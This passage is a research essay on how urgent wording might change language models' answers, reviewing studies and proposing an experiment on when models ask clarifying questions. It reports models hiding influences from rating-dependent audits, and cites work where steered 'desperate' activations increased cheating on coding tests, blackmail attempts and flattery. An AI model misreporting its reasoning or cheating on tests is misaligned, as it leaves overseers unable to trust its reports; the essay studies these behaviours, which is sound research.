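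Suppose that changing the punctuality requirement alters the answer half the time, so the honest rating is 0.5. The check tries only three changes, so the rate it observes will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and never exactly 0.5. The penalty is the square of the gap between the rating and the observed rate. For an honest model, this averages

0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.083.

If the checker mostly audits the parts the model rates as important, the model can avoid this penalty by rating the punctuality requirement 0, because the checker will never look at it. If the checker picks parts at random, a rating of 0 gives an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 whenever it picks this requirement, so the model does better by rating it honestly.

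The researchers first simulated an agent that calculated the best report under each rule. The agent reported no influence for 36.9% of the parts when audits depended on the ratings, but it was always honest when audits were random. Making 10% of the audits random restored honest reports in about 98% of cases.

They then gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models the same choice. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always hid influences under the first rule and reported honestly under the second. But that prompt included an instruction to choose the highest reward shown, so they only had to find the largest number in a list. When the prompt described the audit rule and left the models to work out the consequences, they adapted much less. Repeated rounds with feedback moved their choices in the predicted direction, and two of the strongest models showed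 a difference early in a 20-round game.

This is evidence that models can respond to the terms of a review, mostly when somebody states the payoffs explicitly. It is about how honestly a model explains an answer it has already given, so it doesn't measure commitment.

Making a model answerable for each assumption it lists could distort experiments that count stated assumptions. Suppose the shop owner writes, "List your assumptions, and my manager will question you about each one." Every assumption the model lists then brings another question, and listing none avoids them all. If the model lists fewer assumptions as a result, a researcher would record more commitment, although the model may have detected as many ambiguities as before. Writing "My manager will question you about one script in ten, whatever you list" keeps the reviewer but removes this reason to list fewer assumptions.

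## Why urgent wording might change a model's answers

The sentence "I need this in five minutes" could lead a language model to write less reasoning, and a model that writes fewer tokens does less computation before it answers. This effect would be indirect, because the sentence doesn't reduce the computing power available to the model. In people, a deadline or a noisy room can directly impair thinking.

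Urgent wording might change a model's answers in at least four ways. It might shorten the model's reasoning, lower its threshold for answering, lead it to imitate hurried people, or set off an internal state that resembles pressure. It might also have very little effect, because training has already made models so ready to answer. More than one of these explanations could be true, but each leads to a prediction that the others don't.

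### Less working

The simplest explanation is that urgency shortens the output and the missing text would have improved the answer. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, hurried users got replies that were 5% to 11% shorter, which supports the first claim. Whether the missing text would have helped depends on what it would have contained.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether requests for brevity make models worse at rejecting false premises. Its questions were based on satire and other unreliable sources. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. A misled model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement. Some system prompts were neutral, and others asked for a short answer ("Answer the question briefly"). The short-answer prompts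 significantly changed the results of 11 of the 17 models and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that an effective rebuttal usually takes more words than an invented answer. A model could therefore know that a premise is false but lack the space to explain why, which is a different problem from having too little room to reason. But a rebuttal can be as short as "No country has such a plan." A request for a few words also implies that a short, direct answer exists, which may discourage a model from challenging the question. *Phare* doesn't separate these possibilities, and its prompts explicitly asked for brevity, which a hurried user may not do.

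Shorter answers can also be more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Limiting replies to 50 words on math problems and 10 on reading questions raised the large models' accuracy on these 115 problems by 26 percentage points, from 40%. Their median reply length fell from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that the large models had made mistakes because their answers were too long.

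This result probably overstates the benefit of brevity. Hakim picked the problems because large models had failed on them with the standard prompt, so almost any change to the prompt could have led the models to solve some of them. The small models, which had done well on the same problems, lost only 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the large models' whole gain. A fairer test would also apply the word limit to the other 1,370 problems.

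Tests of the opposite instruction are a better guide to the likely size of the effect. Rodionov and colleagues asked three models to reason with maximum effort on Olympiad-level math problems. Qwen3.5-27B wrote no more than before, while gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more and Gemma 4 31B wrote 15% more. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. So if urgent wording shortens the reasoning by a tenth, that shortening probably does little harm on similar problems. Any harm should be mainly on difficult problems, because when irrelevant text shortened the models' reasoning in the same study, most of the lost accuracy was on problems of medium or high difficulty.

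If this explanation is right, the effect of urgency should disappear when the model writes the same amount of reasoning with and without the urgent sentence. A relaxed request for brevity, such as "Keep your working short, I'm in no rush", should also do as much harm as urgent wording if it shortens the reasoning by the same amount.

### When the answer forms

Cutting a model's reasoning short can change its answer only if the reasoning would have influenced that answer. Several recent experiments suggest that models often lean towards an answer before they write any reasoning.

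Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models that answered yes-or-no questions after reasoning step by step. They recorded each model's internal activations just before the reasoning began and used a simple classifier to predict the final answer from them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social behavior, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Reasoning generally helped most on the logic questions. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on them from 65% to 90%.

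A high score doesn't by itself show that the model had committed to an answer. If a question is easy, activations that contain the right answer will also predict the final one, even if the model could still have changed its answer given a reason to. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, and the models often switched. Some models produced false facts to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the researchers kept pushing throughout the reasoning, so the switches don't show that the decision came before the reasoning. In another test, they replaced the models' reasoning on anachronisms with a misleading version, and every model changed its answer more than half the time, which suggests that the early leaning was strong but reversible.

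*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports a similar result for the decision to call a tool, which is closer to the choice between checking and answering. Activations from before the reasoning started predicted the decision, and changing them could reverse it. So in the shop owner's case, a model might already be more likely to open the customer list, or to write the script without it, before it generates any text.

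An urgent sentence is part of the prompt, so it could shift this early leaning. If it did, the effect would remain even when the reasoning was as long as usual, which the first explanation would not predict. Shorter reasoning should matter most on tasks like the logic questions, where the models seemed to work out much of the answer as they wrote.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives an extreme example of how rarely reasoning can correct an early mistake. The user wants to get a car washed 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs with several system prompts, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation 6 times. The prompt did not mention any hurry. Letting the model think first reduced the rate of wrong answers by only about 5 percentage points. In one run,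 the model mentioned where the car was parked in its reasoning but did not resolve the question.

Jo also tested whether "walk" was detectable before the model wrote its recommendation. A second model, trained to answer questions about another model's activations, predicted whether the answer would be "walk" or "drive". From activations just before the recommendation, it predicted "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time for activations from unrelated text. It also predicted "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in the correct answer, "drive", so the first model may have started from the wrong answer and sometimes corrected it late.

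This evidence is preliminary. It covers one question and one small model, and unrelated text is a weak comparison because any prompt about a car wash 100 meters away suggests walking. The signal for "walk" also didn't become significantly stronger as the recommendation approached. The user had left nothing out, so the model could have avoided its mistake by using the information it had, without asking a question.

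Jo's experiment also shows how a token limit can distort results. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the thinking runs gave wrong answers 45% to 95% of the time, depending on the system prompt. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096, the range was 85% to 100%. At the lower limit, 31 of the 35 runs without an answer had run out of tokens while the model was still thinking. A researcher who combined urgent wording with a tight limit could easily mistake such unfinished replies for caution.

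For an agent, committing too early means fixing a whole course of action too soon. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 research questions and compared its internal activations across runs at the fourth step. On questions where the activations were more alike, the runs later varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). They call this similarity "representational commitment".

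The measure doesn't detect premature commitment, despite the paper's title. Runs that had retrieved similar text also had similar activations, and once the researchers accounted for the text, the correlation between activations and later behavior was close to zero. Activations were also about as similar on questions the agent usually got right (0.90) as on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.93). Agents can settle on an answer early because the evidence is clear. To show that they settled too early, an experiment would need to give them evidence against their answer and see whether they used it.

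Mehta and Datta then told the agent, after the third step, to commit to a strategy before continuing. The length of its runs varied 28% less than with an equally long neutral message. But the neutral message itself made run length somewhat more variable. Compared with no message, the instruction reduced variation by 15%, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 91% with the instruction, 90% with the neutral message and 92% with neither. Since even a direct instruction to commit had no clear effect on accuracy, wording that only hints at urgency could easily change how an agent works without changing how often it is right.

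### A lower threshold for answering

A model might also treat hurry as information about what the user wants. Answering more readily can then be the right decision under the stopping rule. For this explanation to hold, the model must estimate how likely its answer is to be right, compare that estimate with a threshold, and lower the threshold when the user is in a hurry.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. They first measured the probability that each model assigned to its chosen option when it had to answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and modelled the choice as

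P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty).

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

threshold = −(β₀ + β₂ × difficulty) / β₁.

A model's confidence was a far better predictor of whether it abstained than the question's difficulty or subject. Strengthening the activations associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B made the model abstain less, and weakening them made it abstain more. Models also adjusted how often they abstained when the prompt told them to answer only above a stated level of confidence.

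The formula can show whether hurry lowers the model's confidence threshold for answering or makes abstention depend less on confidence. In an invented example that ignores difficulty, β₀ is 5 and β₁ is −10, so the threshold is 0.5 and a model with 60% confidence abstains 27% of the time. If hurry lowers β₀ to 3, the threshold falls to 0.3 and the model abstains 5% of the time at the same confidence, but it still abstains much more often when it is unsure. If hurry instead changes β₀ to 1 and β₁ to −2, the threshold stays at 0.5, but the model abstains 45% of the time at 60% confidence and 55% at 40%, so confidence has little effect on whether it answers. A user in a hurry might welcome the first change, but the second has no obvious benefit.

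The third step has much less support. Kumaran and colleagues told the models what threshold to use, but a model would have to infer one from "I need this in five minutes". The negotiation results suggest that some models can, since GPT-5.1 became much more likely to accept an offer when shown that time was running out. But Mistral 7B did about equally badly with one-second and five-second deadlines. Confidence is also a poor measure of whether a request is missing information, so a model could apply a sensible threshold to the wrong quantity.

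Urgent wording could instead raise the model's confidence without changing the threshold. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, models' stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. In an earlier experiment, irrelevant opening remarks raised stated confidence, so an urgent sentence might raise it simply by being in the prompt.

Urgent wording may also change the words a model uses while it reasons. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for phrases that went with high or low confidence in seven models' reasoning about multiple-choice questions. In one DeepSeek model, phrases containing "hmm" or "wait", which people usually use to express doubt, often went with higher confidence. The paper also lists "maybe" and "perhaps" among the words that raise confidence,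 but its figures for this model show lower confidence with "perhaps" alone and higher confidence with some longer phrases that include it.

Ozaki and colleagues then told the models to avoid the phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. They take this as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. However, telling models to use the same phrases also shrank the gap in five of the seven. Some of the improvement came from accuracy, which rose from 27% to 50% for Qwen2.5 when it avoided the phrases. Because opposite instructions had similar effects, these results are poor evidence that the phrases caused the overconfidence.

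So we can't predict whether a model that writes "wait" less often under pressure will become more or less confident. Reasoning length had no effect on confidence in this study, which suggests that shorter reasoning alone wouldn't make a model more confident in its answer.

If urgent wording changes answers by shifting the threshold, the model's behavior should depend on how much a delay or a mistake would harm the user. Suppose the owner writes, "I need this in five minutes, but I'm at my desk and can answer questions right away." A question would cause little delay, so the model should ask about as often as it would without the deadline. It should ask more often if the owner adds that a wrong script would delete real customer records. If urgency only shortened the model's reasoning, its effect wouldn't depend on these details in the same way.

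### Imitating people in a hurry

If people tend to answer urgent messages briefly and decisively, a model trained on such exchanges may do the same without working out how a delay would affect the user.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives a general reason to expect models to imitate human reactions. A model can better predict what a person in a document will write next if it represents that person's state of mind, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant, but developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people. This argument makes imitation plausible, but it isn't a test of how models respond to hurried requests.

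It is also unclear what a model would imitate. The user is in a hurry, but the assistant isn't, and people who handle urgent requests for a living often begin with questions, as when an emergency dispatcher asks for the address. But a colleague who gets a message asking for a file "right now" may just send the likeliest one. Imitation could therefore make a model ask more questions in one setting and fewer in another. This makes it a weak explanation, because it could be made to fit almost any result after the fact.

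The imitation explanation is testable only if it predicts the effect of the setting before the experiment. The same deadline should lead to more questions when the prompt resembles a call to a dispatcher and fewer when it resembles a chat between colleagues, even if a mistake would do equal harm in both. Style should also matter when there is no time pressure. Suppose the owner sends a hurried-looking message, "hey need a dedupe script thx!!", but adds that there is no deadline. A model that imitates should commit sooner than it would with a carefully written version, while a model that only weighs the value of time should treat the two alike.

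### Little room for an increase

Training may have made models so ready to answer that urgent wording can't make them much readier. Raters may prefer a finished answer over a clarifying question, and many tests give no credit for "I don't know". Dora reports that the models people liked best when comparing replies weren't necessarily the most resistant to making things up.

For example, in tests of tool use, Le Jeune and colleagues removed a detail that the tool needed from the user's request, so the model should have held back. Of the changes they tested, this one lowered accuracy the most, because models tended to invent the missing detail even without pressure. Dora describes a tool that needs a person's first name, surname and age when the user has given only the names. The model can ask for the age or make one up. This closely resembles the shop owner's request.

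Llama 3.1 70B was similarly ready to answer in an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. They warned it in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", yet it abstained on only 4% of the questions. They left it out of their analysis because it abstained too rarely to study. Every question did have a correct option, so answering wasn't necessarily a mistake, but so little variation in whether the model answered would also hide any effect of urgency.

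The same effect of urgency is harder to detect in a model that already answers almost every request. Suppose that urgency multiplies the odds of answering by 1.65. A model that answers half of a set of unclear requests would then answer 62% of them. A model that already answers 98% would answer 98.8%, and an experimenter would need thousands of requests to detect that increase reliably.

This explanation is incomplete. The medical safety prompt made models noticeably more cautious, and the urgent line in the negotiations led to more deals, so models can commit more readily than they already do on some tasks.

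When a model already answers nearly every question, an effect of urgent wording might be hard to see, but this doesn't explain what causes the effect. If the high answer rate is hiding it, a hurried sentence that made no visible difference should make one after a cautious instruction lowers the rate to about half. If the sentence still does nothing, the lack of an effect on the original prompt had some other cause.

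### A state that resembles pressure

The most speculative explanation is that urgent messages set off a pattern of activations that acts like stress or desperation in people and makes the model more likely to commit to an answer early. The model could have such a pattern without feeling anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of roughly this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion. They subtracted the average across all emotions from each of these to get a "vector" for that emotion. The "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to produce the words "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", so the model links urgency with desperation, at least in its vocabulary.

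The vectors respond to the situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking either 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol or a dangerous 8,000. The vector for "terrified" was more active with the larger dose, although the rest of the message was identical. A model could therefore react more strongly to a calm message about chest pain than to a frantic request for a birthday poem.

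The researchers also changed the model's activations to test what the vectors do. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about some of the activities lowered their ratings by 303 points on average. A drop that large would cut the model's chance of choosing an activity from 50% to about 15%. They report that the vectors also affect how often the model flatters users, attempts blackmail and cheats on tests of its work. According to The Decoder, strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating on a coding task, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. In some cases, the model cheated with "desperate" strengthened while its written reasoning remained methodical, so a calm tone doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

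This is strong evidence that representations of emotion can change what a model does. It is much weaker evidence about hurried users, because adding a vector directly is different from sending a message, and none of these outcomes measures how often the model asks a question before answering. The user's emotional state also doesn't simply carry over to the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors at the end of a user's message with those just before the reply and found a correlation of only 0.11. The correlation is low partly because they chose messages that called for a reply in a different tone, but the result shows that a panicked message can lead to a calm response.

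They also found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activity. The vectors mostly reflected whatever was relevant to the current or next phrase. The urgent message remains available to the model as it writes, so it could still have a lasting influence, but this is only loosely comparable to a person staying tense for an hour.

*Under Pressure* tested an urgent message more directly and found that the size of the change inside the model was a poor guide to its behavior. A small Qwen model worked on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, with 20 runs for each kind of follow-up message. The urgent message, about a system failure, changed the model's activations the most, by 41 units from the calm message, but only 3 of the 20 replies contained words that signalled a shortcut. A message that explicitly allowed a shortcut changed the activations by 24 units, the least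 of the seven, yet 11 of its 20 replies contained such words.

The internal measurements also came from the last token of the model's reply, so they may partly reflect what the model had just written rather than a state that led it to write that. Adding the activation pattern from the permission message raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 52% to 59% in a model with 2 billion parameters, as expected, but lowered it from 16% to 12% in the 0.8-billion version. The test used only four prompts, so neither result is strong evidence.

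The clearest test would be to suppress the "desperate" vector while a model processes an urgent request. If a pressure-like state makes the model ask fewer questions, suppressing the vector should bring the number back to normal, even though the model still has the deadline information. If the model is instead adjusting its threshold to save the owner's time, suppression should make little difference. The vector also promotes the word "urgent", so suppressing it might remove the deadline information as well as the pressure. To check for this, the experimenter would have to ask the model afterward when the owner needs the script.

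## An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

The experiment would add only a hurried sentence to each request, let the model ask a question or decline, and check whether it should have done so. None of the studies above did all three, but a single researcher could. The experiment needs several hundred short requests, a program that sends them to a few models, and a reliable way to label the replies. The shop owner's request can be one of the several hundred.

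### Pairs of requests

Each item comes in two versions that differ by one sentence. In the complete version, the owner adds, "Two entries are duplicates if they have the same phone number, and you should keep the newer one," and the incomplete version leaves this out. If a model answers more of the incomplete requests when the user is hurried, it may have lowered its threshold for answering or become worse at noticing gaps. Comparing how often it answers each version separates these explanations, because the two rates give both d′ (how well it tells the versions apart) and c (its threshold for answering).

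In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), training a model on one payphone problem that left out the initial rate made it abstain more often on other unanswerable questions. Training on the same problem with the sentence giving that rate restored, and every later word unchanged, hardly affected abstention.

The two versions should also come from the same source. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions that required several facts and unanswerable questions that required only one. Afterward, the model declined 62% of the one-fact questions it could have answered, up from 6%. It had apparently learned to go by the type of question instead of checking whether the information was there.

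To create such pairs for their benchmark, they removed or blurred the key fact in each passage, and two postgraduate students checked the passages that a language model had rewritten. Between 76% and 79% of these passed, so a researcher who wants 300 pairs would need to write about 400. All 39 models sometimes gave the right answer even when the key fact was missing, presumably from memory. Using private or invented material, such as a made-up customer list, avoids this problem.

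An incomplete request belongs in the experiment only if its plausible readings lead to different scripts. One of the prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses similar logic, telling a model to answer an ambiguous question if it has no different answer for any other reading. *AbstentionBench* distinguishes requests whose intent is unclear from those whose background material lacks a detail, and the experiment should include both. Questions to which nobody knows the answer are unsuitable, because no added sentence could complete them.

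### The urgency conditions

Here is the incomplete version in each urgency condition:

| Condition | Prompt |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | "Here is my customer list. Write a script that removes the duplicate customers." |
| Neutral sentence | "Here is my customer list. I take the train home, and it makes five stops. Write a script that removes the duplicate customers." |
| Hurried user | "Here is my customer list. I have to catch my train home in five minutes. Write a script that removes the duplicate customers." |
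| Hurried bystander | "Here is my customer list. My neighbor has to catch her train in five minutes. Write a script that removes the duplicate customers." |

Each added sentence has ten words, appears in the same place, and mentions a train and the number five. The main comparison is between the sentence about a hurried user and the neutral sentence. Comparing the neutral sentence with no added sentence shows the effect of any extra remark, and the sentence about a hurried bystander shows whether it matters who is in a hurry. The model's standing instructions are the same in every condition and allow it to ask questions or decline.

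Text meant to be neutral can easily contain cues about urgency. Mehta and Datta compared an instruction to commit with a neutral message that included the words "There is no particular urgency" and invited the agent to work at its own pace. This was reasonable for their purpose, but in a study of urgency it would mean telling the control group to relax.

The bystander sentence has a similar weakness. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that models infer a whole situation from small hints. Told that a product costs $8 instead of $5, a model may assume that competitors' prices have risen too. Given the bystander sentence, it might likewise assume that the owner is driving the neighbor to the station. At the end of each conversation, the researcher can ask the model whether anyone is waiting for the script. The researcher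 can then exclude the conversations in which the model says the neighbor is waiting and check whether the results change.

The experiment should use about ten reasons for being in a hurry, such as a meeting or a child to collect from school, because one sentence about a train isn't enough to represent hurry in general. Each reason should have its own neutral and bystander versions. If only the train sentence has an effect, the cause is probably something about trains.

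### Irrelevant text, a reviewer and a prior argument

Three other conditions are each present in half of the prompts:

- **Irrelevant text.** Several pages of weather records from another task come before the request.
- **Accountability.** The prompt opens with "My colleague will ask you to explain your choices." The control sentence is "My colleague also works in the shop on Saturdays." The cue comes first because its timing mattered in the human experiments.
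- **Informational base.** The owner adds, "My assistant would match on email, because people keep the same email for years." This gives the model an argument for one answer, but the owner hasn't agreed with it, so the incomplete request remains incomplete.

With the prior argument, we can test for the persuasion reversal that noise produced in the jury experiment. The shop item is poorly suited to this test because models already know that email addresses usually identify one person. Invented fields, such as a "K-number" and an "R-number", would give a model that hasn't seen the argument much less basis for an answer.

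Reusing the original jury case would be simpler, but a model may have read about the study. Lin advises against copying materials from well-known human studies and recommends testing several versions with the same meaning. In one of Lin's examples, GPT-4's accuracy on a test about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that small changes in wording that greatly change the meaning can make human and model responses diverge. This happened even with Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. So a prompt that works on people has to be tested again on models, and the results wouldn't be evidence about people.

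Four urgency conditions and three conditions that are each present or absent give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. Each combination has a complete and an incomplete version, which makes 64 prompts per item and 19,200 first replies per model for 300 items. Leaving out the irrelevant text and the reviewer would reduce this to 4,800 replies.

### What to measure

Each first reply gets one of four labels: answers without comment, answers with a stated assumption, asks a question, or declines. The commitment rate is the share of first replies with either of the first two labels, but the results should also list those two separately. Another label records whether the reply mentions the missing detail. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses one judge prompt for noticing a gap and another for abstaining, which distinguishes models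 that notice the gap and answer anyway from models that miss it.

Counting questions isn't enough either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that "Can you provide more details?" is easy for users to answer but gives them little guidance. A question should count in full only if it asks for the detail that the researcher removed.

In a second message, the researcher asks which field the model would match on if it had to choose now, and how likely that choice is to be what the owner wants. The message goes into every conversation, even if the model has already written a script. Otherwise the researcher could measure revision only in conversations where the model had answered, and hurry might change which conversations those are.

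In a third message, a colleague argues for the other field. If the model chose email, the colleague points out that some married couples share an email address. In a control version, the colleague only repeats the preference, because repetition alone can change a model's answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found that when models ended a conversation with an answer adopted from a persistent user, 84% of those answers had first appeared right after the first push, so one message should be enough. The revision score is the drop in the model's stated probability after the argument, minus the drop after repetition. A model that freezes would have a low score.

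Measuring how much weight the model gives to early evidence requires a separate set of conversations. In some, the owner mentions that some couples share an email address, then that several customers have changed their phone numbers. In the others, the order is reversed. Suppose the model chooses email 60% of the time when the changed phone numbers, which favor email, come first and 50% when they come last. Early evidence then has a 10-point advantage. Models may favor the start or end of a prompt for reasons unrelated to hurry, so the experiment should test whether the hurried sentence changes this gap.

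The complete versions are the most useful for measuring confidence, because the owner's rule makes one choice correct. The researcher can compare the model's average stated probability with how often it chooses correctly. On the incomplete versions, a stated probability of 95% would be a warning sign, since nothing in the prompt justifies it.

### Holding the reasoning constant

Wang and colleagues found that hurried users got slightly shorter replies. To find out whether shorter reasoning causes earlier commitment, a researcher needs a model whose reasoning can be edited, usually an open-weight one. The researcher saves the model's reasoning for the neutral and hurried versions of each prompt, then swaps the two and has the model write only the final reply.

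Suppose that a hurried sentence normally raises the commitment rate from 70% to 80%. Two simple explanations would predict these rates:

| Prompt | Reasoning comes from | If the reasoning carries the effect | If the sentence acts directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral prompt | 70% | 70% |
| Neutral | Hurried prompt | 80% | 70% |
| Hurried | Neutral prompt | 70% | 80% |
| Hurried | Hurried prompt | 80% | 80% |

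If the rate follows the reasoning, the cause may be the content of the reasoning rather than its length. The hurried reasoning might include a remark such as "the user has no time, so I'll pick email." To test this, the researcher can cut the neutral reasoning to the length of the hurried reasoning. If the cut version also produces 80%, the missing text matters. If it stays at 70%, something in the hurried reasoning's content is responsible. Larger cuts, of 25% and 50%, would show whether length matters at all for these requests.

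More reasoning doesn't always make models more cautious. Zhang and colleagues ran twelve Qwen models with and without their thinking mode, and ten of them answered more of the unanswerable questions when they thought first. Qwen3.6-27B answered 57% of them with thinking and 28% without. This is evidence that shortening the reasoning could make some models commit less often, though it isn't a clean test because thinking mode may change more than the length of the reasoning.

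### Stating the harm from a mistake

If a hurried sentence works by lowering the model's threshold, most of its effect should disappear when the prompt states how long a question takes to answer and how much damage a mistake would do. The researcher can test this by adding the same sentence to both the neutral and the hurried prompts: "A question takes me ten seconds to answer, and a wrong script would ruin my only copy."

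The train now gives the model almost no extra reason to guess, so a model that weighs delay against harm should commit about equally often whether or not the owner has a train to catch. In another version, the owner has a backup and can't reply until evening. The same model should commit much more often there, with or without the train.

The sentence about the only copy leaves the model to infer that it should ask, unlike the praise for caution that Ahmed and colleagues used.

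The warning could also make the model ask about nearly every incomplete request, because it knows there is only one copy. Hurry would then have little room to lower the rate of asking, so equal rates with and without hurry would be weak evidence that hurry has no effect. In that case, the researcher should describe a smaller harm, such as a wrong script that would take an hour to undo. The versions that state no harm are still needed to test whether hurry changes how often the model commits without asking, although they can't show whether the change was a mistake.

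### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the predicted effect of hurry on commitment in three tests, and whether the persuasion reversal should appear:

| Explanation | Hurried bystander | Same reasoning in both conditions | Cost of questions and mistakes stated | Persuasion reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less working | Only if the reasoning gets shorter | Disappears | Remains | No |
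| Lower threshold for a hurried user | None | Mostly remains | Disappears | No |
| Imitation of hurried people | Weak, depending on style | Mostly remains | Mostly remains | Unclear |
| Little room for an increase | None visible | None visible | May appear if the cost lowers the baseline | None visible |
| A state that resembles pressure | Some effect | At least partly remains | Remains | Yes, if it works like the human motive |

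The best test of the threshold explanation is whether the user's hurry has an effect, the neighbor's doesn't, and the effect disappears when the prompt states the consequences. A pressure-like state should respond to urgency anywhere in the prompt, so even the neighbor's train might trigger it. If that state resembles the human need for closure, irrelevant text should have a similar effect to hurry, and the reviewer should partly offset both.

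The imitation explanation makes the weakest predictions, so the researcher would have to write down in advance which items should lead to more questions and which to fewer. If two explanations are both partly right, a test that should remove the effect might only halve it.

### How many items

Suppose that a model answers 70% of the incomplete requests with the neutral sentence, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 80%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (80% power), the number of independent items per condition is

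n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / 0.1² ≈ 293.

The 0.75 is the average of the two rates, and 0.1 is the difference between them. The calculation assumes different items in each condition. Using the same items in both is more efficient, because models tend to guess on some requests whatever the wording. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for such paired comparisons. With one reply per condition and a correlation of 0.5 between an item's two replies, the formula gives about 147 items. The true correlation is unknown before a pilot study, so 300 items is a sensible target.

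Telling the explanations apart takes more data than detecting an effect. Suppose the model commits 80% of the time when the user is in a hurry, 70% when the neighbor is, and 70% in each case's control. Detecting the difference between the two effects would take about 620 independent items in each of the four groups. Reusing items reduces this number too, but 300 may still be too few for some rows of the prediction table.

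If a model always guesses "email" for the shop owner's list, asking it ten times gives little more information than asking once. *GYROval* (2026) describes a standard correction for this, which divides the number of replies by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of replies per item and ρ is how strongly replies to the same item resemble each other. With 30 items, 10 replies each and ρ = 0.8, the 300 replies give as much information as 300/8.2 ≈ 37 independent ones.

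Collecting a few replies per item is still useful. In an example where items are spread evenly in difficulty, Miller calculates that two replies per item reduce the variance of the average score by a third compared with one reply, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Beyond two to four replies, the money is better spent on new items.

In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the researchers planned to reach their sample size by repeating each of 36 programming tasks. They later concluded that the task was the proper unit of analysis, so the planned power no longer applied. For one model, they observed a 27.6-point effect of wording, but the design could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more.

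A logistic model can combine all the replies:

log-odds of commitment = β₀ + β₁(hurried) + β₂(incomplete) + β₃(hurried × incomplete) + item effect + model effect.

"Hurried" is 1 for a hurried user and 0 for the neutral sentence, and "incomplete" is 1 for incomplete requests. The full analysis has similar terms for the other conditions. The item effect, which is the same for both versions of a request, accounts for some requests leading to more guesses than others. The model should also let the effect of hurry vary between items.

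β₁ measures how hurry affects commitment on complete requests, and β₁ + β₃ measures how it affects commitment on incomplete ones. If hurry only lowers the threshold, β₁ should be positive and β₃ close to zero. For example, a rise in the commitment rate from 70% to 80% multiplies the odds of commitment by (0.8/0.2)/(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1.7. If hurry instead makes the model worse at telling complete requests from incomplete ones, β₃ should be positive.

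If the experiment tests only a few language models, the analysis should give each its own fixed effect, and the conclusions should apply only to those models. Lin considers statistical generalization from fewer than five models highly unreliable. According to *GYROval*, even with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

The researcher should register the main comparison before collecting data and correct for the number of other tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free Python library, can calculate power, apply the correction and compute confidence intervals that account for repeated replies. Chandrahas used it to recheck a ranking of nine models on about 14,000 questions. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models, each 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not statistically significant.

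### What could go wrong

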